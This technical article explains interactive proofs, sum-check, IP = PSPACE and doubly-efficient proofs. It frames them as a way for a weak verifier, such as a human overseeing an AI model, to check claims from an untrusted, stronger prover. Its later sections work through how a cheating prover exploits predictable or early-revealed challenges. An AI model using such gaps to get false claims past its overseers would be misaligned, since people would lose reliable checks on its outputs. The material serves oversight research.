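# Interactive proofs and computationally sound arguments as assurance against a stronger prover

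## Checking claims from a source that is stronger than the checker

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a weak party, called the verifier, checks a claim by questioning a much more powerful party it does not trust, called the prover. The verifier uses randomness to choose its questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. It can make a mistake, but the protocol's designer can calculate the probability of a mistake and make it as small as desired.

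The idea dates from 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff first presented their definition. In the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), they credit László Babai with independently conceiving a closely related idea. The subject belongs to cryptography and to complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. AI safety researchers have since taken it up. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat an AI model as the prover and a human as the verifier.

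Such protocols are needed because finding an answer can be far harder than recognising one. In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about covering every edge of a network exactly twice with closed loops. Mathematicians had struggled with it for more than fifty years, but they can read the proof, which is short, as Noga Alon of Princeton remarks in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026).

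Some claims take more work to check. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by early October 2026. Some of the results come with a formalization in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof; others were still at earlier stages of verification. Many true claims, such as "no better plan exists", may have no short proof.

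### An untrusted suggester and a small checker

Suppose now that the checker has to act on what it accepts. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent built for this, which they call the suggester-verifier architecture. It starts from a fallback policy, a default action for every observation, which may be as tame as "do nothing". An intelligent but not fully trusted program, the suggester, tries to improve on the default. Given an observation o, the suggester returns an action a together with a formal proof, in a fixed theory such as the standard axioms of set theory, of the statement

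EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

where EU is expected utility. A small core checks the proof. If the proof is valid the agent takes action a, and if it is faulty or missing the agent takes the default action.

The core needs only a definition of expected utility (EU) in the language of the theory and the ability to check a derivation. It never has to compute an expected utility itself. The agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however clever or hostile the suggester is, provided that the theorems of the theory are true and that EU measures the right thing.

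The design is closely related to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Both designs run into the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an agent has in trusting proofs made by its successors. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a current version in which the proposer can be a language model and the trusted part is a small mechanical "gate". In one working example, the system being modified is a programming-language interpreter, and the gate requires a Lean proof that each change extends the language without changing its existing behavior. The gate accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. It rejects a change that would double every numeric result, because no proof of the required property exists.

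A suggester may have excellent grounds for an action but be unable to turn them into the formal derivation the core demands. The core then discards the suggestion, which wastes much of the suggester's search power. People who tried to build descendants of the Gödel machine ran into this problem. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* drops the proof requirement because proving most changes beneficial is "impossible in practice", and tests each change on coding benchmarks instead. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) identify the difficulty more precisely. They argue that formal reasoning handles uncertainty well enough, but that the formal route requires a model of a complex learning system and a proof about it, which are hard to obtain.

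The remedy is to tolerate a bounded chance of error. The system compares each candidate change with the current version on fresh test data, and the probability of wrongly accepting the change on attempt k is at most α_k. These limits add up to a total δ that the user picks in advance. For example, α_k = δ/(k(k+1)) works for an endless series of attempts. The chance of ever adopting a change that fails to improve the score is then at most δ, because it can't exceed the sum of the error probabilities for each attempt.

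A budget like this is needed because small risks accumulate. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. In one setting, a policy that adopted every change that looked better on eight sampled tasks adopted at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs.

The bound of Wu and colleagues assumes that the test data are fair draws from the distribution that matters, and it covers only the measured score. An interactive proof also has a small, known chance of error, but it needs no assumption about data because the randomness comes from the verifier's own coin flips and the claim is precise and mathematical. A forum question, *Can an agent use interactive proofs to check the alignment of succesors?*, proposes that when a weak agent A builds a stronger agent B, B should have to convince A by interactive proof that each action B suggests is good.

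### Completeness, soundness and repetition

Formally, a claim is a statement of the form "x belongs to L", where x is a string of symbols and L is a set of strings, such as the set of all satisfiable logical formulas. The verifier follows a fixed procedure that runs in time at most polynomial in the length of x. The honest prover follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes for true claims. The protocol must meet two conditions.

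- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest prover gets it accepted with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, then whatever strategy the prover adopts, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε. The smallest such ε is the soundness error.

The guarantee is strong mainly because it holds for "whatever strategy" the prover uses, including strategies that no physical computer could carry out. The verifier therefore doesn't need to know anything about the prover's program. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coins.

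Under this definition, acceptance is strong evidence for the claim, but rejection is no evidence against it, because a prover can always fail on purpose. A suggester-verifier agent takes its default action when it rejects a proposal, so a prover that fails on purpose can only make it miss an opportunity.

A soundness error of 1/2 sounds useless, but repetition repairs it. Let the verifier run the protocol k times in succession, with fresh coins each time, and accept only if every run ends in acceptance. A cheating prover may remember all the earlier runs and adapt to them. Those runs reveal nothing about coins that the verifier has yet to toss, so the chance of surviving the next one is still at most 1/2, and the chance of surviving all k is at most

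1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 2^−k.

Each run adds the same amount of work and halves the chance of accepting a false claim, so twenty runs bring that chance below one in a million. An agent that expects to judge a million claims, and wants less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting any false one, needs forty runs per claim, since 10^6 × 2^−40 is about 9 × 10^−7.

If the honest prover sometimes fails, requiring every run to pass would reject true claims. The verifier instead accepts a claim if most runs pass. When true claims pass a single run with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, the probability of a wrong verdict in either direction falls exponentially with the number of runs.

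### What the small error buys

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they demand, and four classes provide a scale for how much a verifier can check.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
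- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time, so the certificate itself may be exponentially long.

Each class contains the one before it. An ordinary written proof corresponds to NP. The prover sends a certificate, the verifier checks it, and neither uses randomness.

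Interaction alone does not let a verifier check more than it could with a written certificate. If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out every question beforehand and write down the entire conversation, which then serves as a certificate. A written certificate also suffices if the verifier tosses coins but can never accept a false claim, because the record of any accepting conversation, including the coin tosses, then proves the claim. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note both facts in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991). Interactive proofs can therefore go beyond NP only if the verifier accepts a small risk of accepting a false claim. The gain is large, because a verifier that may ask polynomially many questions can then check every claim in PSPACE and nothing outside it, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE.

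### An example with two graphs

The same article contains the best-known small example. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling.

Proving that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because it means showing that every relabelling fails. A pair of graphs on 20 points allows about 2.4 × 10^18 relabellings. Some pairs may have an obvious difference, but no known form of short certificate works for all pairs.

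The verifier can nonetheless check the claim with one question. Both parties know the graphs G₀ and G₁.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, relabels the points of the chosen graph at random, and sends the result, H, to the prover.
2. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph from which H came.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer matches its coin.

Suppose G₀ is a hexagon and G₁ is two separate triangles. Each has six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours. However the verifier shuffles the labels, H is in one piece if it came from G₀ and in two if it came from G₁, so the honest prover always names the right graph. The same holds for any two non-isomorphic graphs, because H is isomorphic to exactly one of them and a strong enough prover can find out which.

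Now suppose the claim is false, so that some relabelling σ turns G₀ into G₁. Applying a relabelling π to G₁ gives the same graph as applying σ and then π to G₀. As π runs through all the relabellings, so does the combination of σ and π, each occurring once. Every possible H is therefore exactly as likely to come from G₀ as from G₁, and once the prover has seen H the coin is still fifty-fifty:

Pr[coin = 0 | H] = Pr[coin = 1 | H] = 1/2.

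No method of computing an answer from H is right more than half the time, however much computation it uses. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send m shuffled graphs at once, each with its own coin flip, and require all m answers to be correct. The soundness error is then 2^−m, and the exchange takes two messages.

When the graphs are isomorphic, H contains no information about the verifier's coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't recover it, as it might if H were an encryption of the coin. The protocol still depends on the coin staying secret, because a prover that could see it would pass every test. In Babai's version of interactive proofs, the Arthur–Merlin games, the prover sees every toss, so this protocol would be worthless there. But Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any problem with a secret-coin protocol also has one in which the prover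 sees the coins, with at most two extra messages.

The honest prover needs enough computing power to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. A polynomial-time machine with a black box for this problem could play the part. The requirement is less demanding than it seemed in 1991, because in 2015 Babai announced an algorithm for the problem whose running time grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial.

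### Two meanings of "cannot cheat"

The graph protocol has statistical soundness, meaning that its error bound holds against every prover strategy, whatever the prover's computing power. Many other protocols have only computational soundness, meaning that their bound holds against provers that cannot solve a stated hard problem within stated resources. A prover that can solve the problem within those resources may get false claims accepted at will.

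Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, proposed keeping the word "proof" for protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, and calling a protocol an "argument" if the verifier's confidence must rest on an assumption. They cite one of their earlier protocols, in which a prover could "prove" a false statement if it had a very fast method of factoring large numbers, which nobody had shown to be impossible.

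The difference between statistical and computational soundness matters in practice when the source is stronger than the checker. A statistical bound does not change as the prover improves, whereas a computational bound depends on an assumption about what the prover cannot do. The checker consults a stronger prover because it can solve problems that the checker cannot.

Designers still choose computational soundness because it is much more efficient. Chen and colleagues give protocols of both kinds for checking a computation that consults an outside source and tolerates a few wrong answers from it. In the statistically sound protocol, the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation and the number of stages at which the computation consults the source. The computationally sound protocol takes a constant number of rounds, and its verifier queries the source fewer times.

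## Interactive proofs that hold against unlimited computing power

The graph protocol works for one special problem. A general method must handle any long computation, and the most obvious approach fails. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) calls this approach "cut-and-choose". A prover claims that a machine, started in a known state, reaches a certain final state after T steps. The prover sends the state at the halfway point, and the verifier picks one of the two halves at random. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left, which the verifier checks itself.

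If the claimed final state is wrong, at least one half contains an error, but the prover can keep the other half flawless. In each round the verifier has a 1/2 chance of picking the flawless half, and once it does, it can no longer catch the prover. For a computation of T steps, it therefore catches a false claim with probability only 1/T. If the computation has a million steps, the verifier would need about 700,000 repetitions for an even chance of catching a false claim, and it could run the computation itself with less work.

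Cut-and-choose fails because a lie can be confined to one place, which random spot checks rarely hit. Polynomials solve this problem because two different polynomials of low degree differ at almost every point, so checking one random point usually reveals the difference.

### The sum-check protocol

The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which grew out of a technique that Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). The two parties calculate in a finite field F, a number system with finitely many elements that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The number of elements is written |F|. The simplest finite fields are the integers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder on division by p.

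Both parties know a polynomial g in v variables. The prover claims that C is the sum of g over all inputs made of zeros and ones:

C = Σ g(x₁, …, x_v), over all (x₁, …, x_v) in {0,1}^v.

The sum has 2^v terms, too many for the verifier to add up, but the verifier can compute g at any single point. The prover and the verifier proceed as follows.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. If the prover is honest, this is g with X in place of x₁, summed over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
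2. The verifier checks that the degree of g₁ is no higher than the degree of x₁ in g, and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = C. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. The new claim is that g₁(r₁) is the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, x_v) over all 0/1 values of x₂, …, x_v.
4. They treat x₂ in the same way, with g₁(r₁) in place of C, then x₃, and so on for v rounds.
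5. After the last round the verifier computes g(r₁, …, r_v) itself. It accepts if the result equals g_v(r_v), the value that the prover's last polynomial predicts.

Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms, much as cut-and-choose halves the computation. In cut-and-choose the verifier in effect picks r from {0,1}, but here it picks r from the whole field. This is possible because g is defined at every point in the field, even though the original claim involves only zeros and ones.

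The protocol is public-coin, meaning the verifier sends only random field elements and keeps none of them secret. However, the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next element, and that element must be truly random.

### Why a false sum rarely survives

The error bound relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. They agree only at the roots of their difference, which is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d. Each root r lets us divide out a factor (X − r), which lowers the degree by one, so there are at most d roots.

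Suppose that C is wrong, and let s₁ be the polynomial an honest prover would send. Since s₁(0) + s₁(1) is the true sum, s₁ fails the verifier's check. To pass, the prover must send a different polynomial g₁. If x₁ has degree d₁ in g, then g₁ and s₁ agree on at most d₁ points, and the verifier's random point is one of these with probability at most d₁/|F|.

If it misses them, g₁(r₁) is not the true value of the remaining sum. The prover then enters the second round with another false claim, about half as many terms, and the same argument applies again. A falsehood that persists through the last round ends up as a wrong value for g at a single point, which the verifier computes for itself. To escape, the prover needs at least one lucky field element somewhere in the v rounds, so

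soundness error ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_v) / |F|.

MIT's lecture handout *SumCheck* (2026) gives an example in the field of seven elements, with g = x₁ + x₂ and r₁ = 5. In the second round the prover should send 5 + X but sends 4X. Both polynomials pass the consistency check, because 5 + 6 and 0 + 4 both equal 4 modulo 7. The verifier then picks 3, where the prover's polynomial gives 5 but the correct one gives 1, so the verifier rejects. The two polynomials agree only at X = 4, so this cheat works one time in seven. Verifiers in practice use far larger fields.

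### A prover that claims 13

Take g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz. Over the eight 0/1 inputs, the first term contributes 8 and the other two contribute 2 each, so the sum is 12. The honest prover's first message is

g(X,0,0) + g(X,0,1) + g(X,1,0) + g(X,1,1) = 8X³ + 2X + 1.

This polynomial has the values 1 at X = 0 and 11 at X = 1, which add up to the required 12. Suppose the verifier picks X = 3, where the value is 223. The honest prover answers with 111 + Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 111 + 112 = 223. The verifier picks Y = 5, which gives 116. The prover's last polynomial is 54 + 8Z, and 54 + 62 = 116. The verifier picks Z = 4, which gives 86. It then computes g(3, 5, 4) = 54 + 12 + 20 = 86 itself and accepts because the values match.

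Now suppose the prover claims 13. It can't send the honest polynomial, 8X³ + 2X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. It could send 8X³ + 3X + 1, which passes the check but agrees with the honest polynomial only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 3 again, the prover has to defend 226 as the value of a sum that is really 223.

A better cheat uses a polynomial that agrees with the honest one at three points, the most that degree 3 allows. The prover can add −(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4)/30 to the honest polynomial. This raises the sum of the values at 0 and 1 by exactly 1 and changes nothing at X = 2, 3 or 4, so the prover escapes in the first round with probability 3/|F|. Since y and z appear in g only to the first power, each later round offers at most one lucky element. The prover's total chance is at most

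3/|F| + 1/|F| + 1/|F| = 5/|F|.

In the field with 2^61 − 1 elements, that is about 2.2 × 10^−18.

A laptop can find this cheating strategy, and a computer of unlimited power can't do noticeably better. In the bound 5/|F|, 5 is the number of possible points of agreement and |F| is the number of elements the verifier may draw. Neither depends on the prover's speed, memory or cleverness, because no amount of computation gives a non-zero cubic polynomial a fourth root. For more certainty, the verifier can switch to the field with 2^127 − 1 elements, which makes each number they exchange about twice as long and lowers the bound to 3 × 10^−38.

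### From logical formulas to polynomials

Few people need sums of polynomials for their own sake. The protocol matters because many other claims translate into such sums, a step that complexity theorists call arithmetisation. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace the logical connectives as follows:

- "a and b" becomes ab;
- "not a" becomes 1 − a;
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab.

On 0/1 inputs, the resulting polynomial has the same value as the formula. Its sum over all such inputs is the number of satisfying assignments, so the formula is unsatisfiable if and only if the sum is 0.

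No assignment satisfies the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y". Its polynomial, (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y), is 0 at all four 0/1 inputs but can be nonzero elsewhere, such as at x = 2, y = 3, where it is −2. The honest prover's first message is X − X², which is 0 at both X = 0 and X = 1. If the verifier picks 2, the claim "the sum is 0" becomes "the sum over y with x = 2 is −2", and the protocol continues.

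The same steps work when there are too many assignments to check one by one. For example, a formula might have 100 variables that occur 1,000 times in total. Each variable's degree in the polynomial is at most the number of times it occurs, so the degrees add up to at most 1,000. The parties use a prime just above 2^100, so that different counts always have different remainders. The error is then at most 1,000/2^100, or about 8 × 10^−28. The prover sends at most 1,100 coefficients, about 14 kilobytes, to establish a claim about more than 10^30 assignments.

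Interactive proofs cover claims like "no better plan exists", provided that a computer can quickly check whether a proposed plan is better. The claim then becomes that a formula describing a better plan is unsatisfiable. The verifier needs the whole formula to translate it into a polynomial, so this translation, called arithmetisation, fails when part of the computation is a black box.

Lund and colleagues first proved their theorem using a different counting problem, computing the permanent of a matrix. In an N × N matrix, there are N! ways to choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column. The permanent is found by multiplying the entries in each choice and adding up the products. If the rows are people, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 when the person can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give everyone a different job they can do.

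In the interactive proof for the permanent, the verifier keeps a list of claims such as "matrix C has permanent c" and "matrix D has permanent d", and merges them in pairs. For N × N matrices, the permanent of C + x(D − C) is a polynomial in x of degree at most N, and the matrix equals C at x = 0 and D at x = 1. The prover sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 are c and d, picks a random element a of the field F, and keeps only the claim about C + a(D − C). If either old claim was false, the new one is also false, except with probability at most N/|F|. The permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix is a sum of 2.4 × 10^18 products, but the verifier needs only 209 steps, with an error probability below 4 × 10^−15.

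The result surprised theorists, who, as Lund and colleagues recall, had generally believed that interactive proofs reached only slightly beyond NP. Earlier theorems had shown that a machine able to compute permanents can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and allows a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all". Together with the new result, these theorems imply that interactive proofs cover the whole hierarchy. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, soon gave more direct proofs using formulas.

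These protocols take many rounds, whereas the graph protocol took two messages. The extra rounds seem unavoidable, because if a fixed number of rounds sufficed for all claims of unsatisfiability, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which few complexity theorists expect.

### Alternating quantifiers

Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, dates the result for the polynomial hierarchy to 13 December 1989 and Shamir's extension of it to 26 December. Shamir's paper, also titled *IP = PSPACE* (1992), extends interactive proofs from the hierarchy to all of PSPACE.

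Every problem in PSPACE can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether a formula with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", is true. An interactive proof for these formulas is therefore enough to cover all of PSPACE. Such formulas can express, for instance, that the first player in a game can win against every reply.

Quantifiers have simple algebraic counterparts. If P(x) is a polynomial that is 0 or 1 at 0/1 inputs, then

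- "for all x, P(x)" becomes P(0) · P(1);
- "there is an x with P(x)" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)).

In the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", the condition "x differs from y" means "(x or y) and not (x and y)", which becomes P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). Since P(x, 0) = x and P(x, 1) = 1 − x, "there is a y" gives 1 − (1 − x)x = 1 − x + x². This polynomial is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the product is 1 and the statement is true. If the quantifiers are swapped, "for all x" gives y(1 − y), which is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so the statement "there is a y that differs from every x" is false.

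The difficulty is the multiplication. Each quantifier can double the degree of the polynomial in the variables that remain, so after n quantifiers the degree may be around 2^n, and the prover could not even write down its message. Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables to the formula. Alexander Shen found a neater solution, which Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, presents as a linearisation operator:

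(L P)(x) = (1 − x) · P(0) + x · P(1).

The new polynomial has degree at most 1 in x and agrees with P at x = 0 and x = 1, the only values of x that matter for the truth of the formula. In the example, linearisation turns 1 − x + x² into the constant 1.

The verifier has to check these linearisations too, since the prover could cheat on them. Suppose the current claim is that L P has the value u at the field element a. The prover sends P as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that (1 − a)P(0) + aP(1) = u, picks a fresh random element b, and continues with the claim about P(b). For a quantifier it checks the product rule or the "there is" rule instead. Linearising every remaining variable after each quantifier keeps the degrees at 2 or below until the parties reach the original formula. If the formula has n variables that occur m times in all, the errors add up to at most (n²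 + m)/|F|, which again does not depend on the prover's computing power.

### Why PSPACE is the ceiling

No other protocol can take a polynomial-time verifier beyond PSPACE. All possible conversations form a tree that branches over the possible messages at each verifier's or prover's turn, and each branch ends with the verifier accepting or rejecting. The highest probability of acceptance that any prover can achieve is found by working backwards from the ends, averaging over the verifier's messages, weighted by their probabilities, at each verifier's turn and taking the maximum over the possible replies at each prover's turn.

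The tree is exponentially large, but a computer can explore it one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and a few running totals. This takes polynomial memory, though possibly exponential time. A claim with an interactive proof is true exactly when the best chance is high, so the computer can check the claim without a prover. Every problem with an interactive proof therefore lies in PSPACE. Deciding whether a program will ever halt is outside PSPACE, so even a prover with unlimited power can't, in general, convince such a verifier of the answer.

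Giving the verifier more powerful physical devices would not help either. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) covers verifiers whose devices obey any of a broad family of physical theories, including quantum mechanics. For every theory in the family, the class of problems with interactive proofs remains exactly PSPACE as long as the verifier and prover exchange ordinary strings of symbols.

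### What the honest prover has to be able to do

Soundness holds against an unlimited prover, but completeness requires a prover that can carry out its part. Early researchers gave this requirement little thought, and Babai named the prover Merlin, after the wizard. In *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the honest prover's running time in the general protocol at no less than 2^Ω(S log S) for a computation that uses S bits of memory. For a thousand bits, that is around 2^10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent, even if the computation itself finishes in a second.

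A merely superhuman prover may fall far short of this. Even if it knows that a claim is true, it may be unable to complete the proof. For example, a program might find a neat argument that a certain formula with 100 variables is unsatisfiable. The sum-check protocol would still require it to evaluate enormous sums at points like x = 2,834,917, where the formula has no logical meaning and the argument may not help. The straightforward method takes about 2^100 evaluations. If the prover can't compute the sums, the verifier rejects a true claim. The verifier is still safe from deception, but it hasn't learned whether the claim is true.

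The permanent is a more favorable case because the prover only answers questions about other permanents, so an honest prover only needs to be able to compute permanents. Lund and colleagues point out that someone with a program that supposedly computes permanents can therefore check its answers by using the program itself as the prover.

### Doubly-efficient proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum made this a general requirement in *Delegating Computation* (2008). In a doubly-efficient interactive proof, the honest prover runs in time at most polynomial in T, the time the computation itself takes, and the verifier runs in much less time than T. The polynomial limit applies only to the honest prover, so soundness remains statistical. Chen and colleagues build on such proofs for AI oversight because even a highly capable AI model has bounded computing power.

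Counting triangles in a network is a simple example. Let A(x, y) be 1 if a line joins points x and y, and 0 otherwise. The product A(x, y)A(y, z)A(x, z) is 1 when the three points form a triangle, and the sum of these products over all ordered triples is six times the number of triangles.

Applying the sum-check protocol requires writing each point's label in binary and extending A to a polynomial. For any list of 2^v values, exactly one polynomial in v variables takes these values at the 0/1 inputs and has degree at most 1 in each variable. For the two-item list (5, 8), it is 5 + 3X. If two lists differ in even one entry, their extensions over a large field differ at almost every point.

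A network of 1,024 points has about 1.07 billion ordered triples. Each label takes 10 binary digits, so the sum has 30 variables, each of degree 2. The protocol takes 30 rounds, in which the prover sends at most 90 field elements. The error is at most 60/|F|, which is 2.6 × 10^−17 in the field with 2^61 − 1 elements. The verifier's main task is to compute the final value by reading the table of A, which has about a million entries. The prover's work is comparable to going through all the triples, which is the simplest way to count.

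The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extends this to any computation that can be written as a circuit with few layers. Each layer consists of simple gates that take their inputs from the layer below. The prover and the verifier start with a claim about the output. The values in each layer form a list, and the extension of that list at any point is a sum over the gates of the layer below. One run of the sum-check protocol reduces a claim about one layer to two claims about random points in the extension of the layer below, and the parties merge these into one, much as Lund and colleagues merged claims about matrices. They repeat this down to the input, which the verifier has. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol as reducing the claim "this circuit gives this output" to a claim about one random point of the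 input's extension.

For a circuit with T gates in D layers and an input of length n, the verifier's time is about D + n, up to factors that are powers of log T and log n. The honest prover's time is polynomial in T. The wiring must be regular enough for a small program to describe it, because the verifier does not have time to read a list of all the gates. The savings are large for a circuit with a billion gates in a hundred layers, because the verifier's time grows with the number of layers. If each step has to wait for the one before, D is as large as T and the verifier saves nothing.

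### Long computations that use little memory

Many long computations use only a modest amount of memory but have steps that must run in sequence. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a doubly-efficient proof for these in 2016. For a computation with T steps and S bits of memory, the verifier's time is roughly T^σ times a power of S, plus the time to read the input. The designer can choose any small positive constant for σ. A smaller σ requires more rounds, but for a given σ the number of rounds doesn't grow with T.

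The starting point resembles cut-and-choose. The prover reports the machine's state at many regular intervals, which splits one long claim into many shorter ones. If only one of these is false, checking a few at random will probably miss it. The protocol therefore first forces a single error to spread into many, then takes a random sample. Complexity theorists call this batching, where the verifier checks many claims together with much less work than checking each one separately.

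From 2016 until October 2025, the best interactive proofs with a verifier running in time polynomial in n could handle polynomial-memory computations of up to n^((log n)^δ) steps, for a small constant δ. Berger and colleagues then raised this limit to n^O(√(log n / log log n)) with a better way to batch interactive proofs. In June 2026, Chen, Hong and colleagues raised it to n^O(log n) with a simpler protocol that batches the computations directly.

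Their protocol handles k claims of the form "from this state, the machine reaches that state in T steps". The intermediate states of these computations form a table with one row per claim. The prover sends checksums of this table instead of the table itself. They are designed so that any two different tables with the same checksums differ in more than 2d rows, for some number d. To see what happens when at least one claim is false, we can compare the checksums with the table of states that the machine actually passes through.

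- If the true table is more than d rows away from every table that matches the checksums, the prover's version is wrong in many rows, and a random sample of rows will expose it.
- If the true table is within d rows of a matching table, there is only one such table. The checksums pin the prover down to it, and somewhere it contains a false claim about a shorter stretch of computation. The verifier runs the protocol on these shorter stretches and obtains a test that this table fails, so once more no table near the true one passes everything.

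In both cases the verifier can continue with about k/d of the rows. Repeating the procedure shrinks both the number of claims and their length, until the verifier can finish with the circuit protocol. No step assumes that a problem is hard to solve, and the checksums, which come from error-correcting codes, bind a prover of any strength.

In general, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in T, and the verifier's is polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). For T = 2^64 steps, 2^√(log T) is 2^8 = 256, although the verifier's running time grows as some power of that. Rothblum independently reached the same kind of bound in July 2026.

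Cut-and-choose has too large an error to be useful, but its verifier does less work, which grows only with S, n and log T. Rothblum asks which assumptions would allow a protocol to keep the verifier's work that low, up to polynomial factors, with a negligible error and an honest prover that runs in time polynomial in T. No known protocol with statistical soundness does this. Rothblum's solution assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and its soundness is only computational.

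## What the unconditional guarantee still takes for granted

Statistical soundness is a theorem about an idealised exchange of messages. It protects a real verifier only if four premises hold:

- The verifier's coins are random, and the prover cannot predict them.
- The prover fixes each answer before it learns the next challenge.
- The verifier runs exactly the procedure that the soundness theorem describes.
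- The formal claim means what the person relying on it takes it to mean.

### Coins grown from a seed

The sum-check protocol requires truly random challenges, but software usually starts with a short random seed, perhaps 128 or 256 bits, and uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into as many bits as the program needs. The output looks random to anyone who can't recover the seed or find some other weakness in the generator.

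One predictable challenge is enough for a prover to cheat. Take again the prover that claims 13 instead of 12 and, after the first round, has to defend 226 instead of 223. The honest next polynomial is 111 + Y. If the prover knows that the next challenge will be 5, it can send

111 + Y − (Y − 5)/3.

The extra term adds 5/3 at Y = 0 and 4/3 at Y = 1, so the two values add up to 226 and pass the verifier's check. The extra term is zero at Y = 5, so the new claim is the true value, 116. The prover plays the last round honestly and the verifier accepts. A suitable multiple of (Y − r) closes a gap of any size for every challenge r except 1/2.

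If the verifier generates its challenges from a short seed, a strong prover can work out the later ones from the early ones. The triangle-counting protocol uses 30 challenges from a field with 2^61 − 1 elements. Suppose they all come from a 128-bit seed. A wrong seed reproduces the first three challenges with probability about 2^−183, so among 2^128 seeds, the expected number of wrong ones that fit is only about 2^−55. A prover that can try every seed can keep up a false claim for three rounds, then find the right seed and compute the other 27 challenges. In the fourth round it sends a false message that the next challenge won't expose, and it answers honestly from then on. Its chance of getting the false claim accepted rises from at most 2.6 × 10^−17 to almost 1.

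Replacing the verifier's random coins with the output of a seeded generator changes almost nothing against a weaker prover. If such a prover succeeded noticeably more often with generated challenges than with random ones, running it together with the verifier would distinguish the generator's output from random bits. A good generator makes that infeasible, but only for parties with limited computing power. The replacement therefore turns an interactive proof into an argument, though the messages don't reveal the change.

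True randomness would be practical here, since 30 challenges take only 229 bytes. The source doesn't have to be perfect. If, given everything the prover has seen, no field element has a probability above q of being the next challenge, the triangle protocol's error is at most 60q. Even if q is 2^−51, about a thousand times the ideal value, the error is at most 2.7 × 10^−14.

Applebaum and Golombek (2021), in *On the Randomness Complexity of Interactive Proofs and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, show that in several settings a verifier can keep statistical soundness while tossing only about as many random coins as the number of bits it sends. This doesn't reduce the number of coins in sum-check, where the verifier already sends every coin it tosses.

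Pseudorandom coins are less dangerous in a public-coin protocol with two messages. The prover sees all the coins before it gives its only answer, so recovering the seed gains it nothing. The generator only has to ensure that it rarely outputs coins for which some answer would make a false claim pass. A test for such coins has to guess the prover's answer, so the generator must withstand tests that can guess. Such generators exist if and only if certain problems are hard for circuits that can guess, an equivalence that van Melkebeek and Mocelin Sdroievski (2024) describe as well known. Nobody has proved that such problems exist, but whether they do doesn't depend on how powerful the prover is.

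Chen and Tell (2022), in *When Arthur has Neither Random Coins nor Time to Spare*, show that under strong hardness assumptions, any doubly-efficient proof with a constant number of rounds can be turned into a written proof that a verifier can check without random coins in about the same time. The soundness is computational, because convincing proofs of false claims may exist but an efficient prover has only a negligible chance of finding one.

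### The order of events

Even perfectly random challenges don't protect the verifier if the prover learns one too early. To avoid 30 round trips, a programmer might send all 30 challenges in one message, and a cheating prover could then close the gap between its false claim and the true value in the first round.

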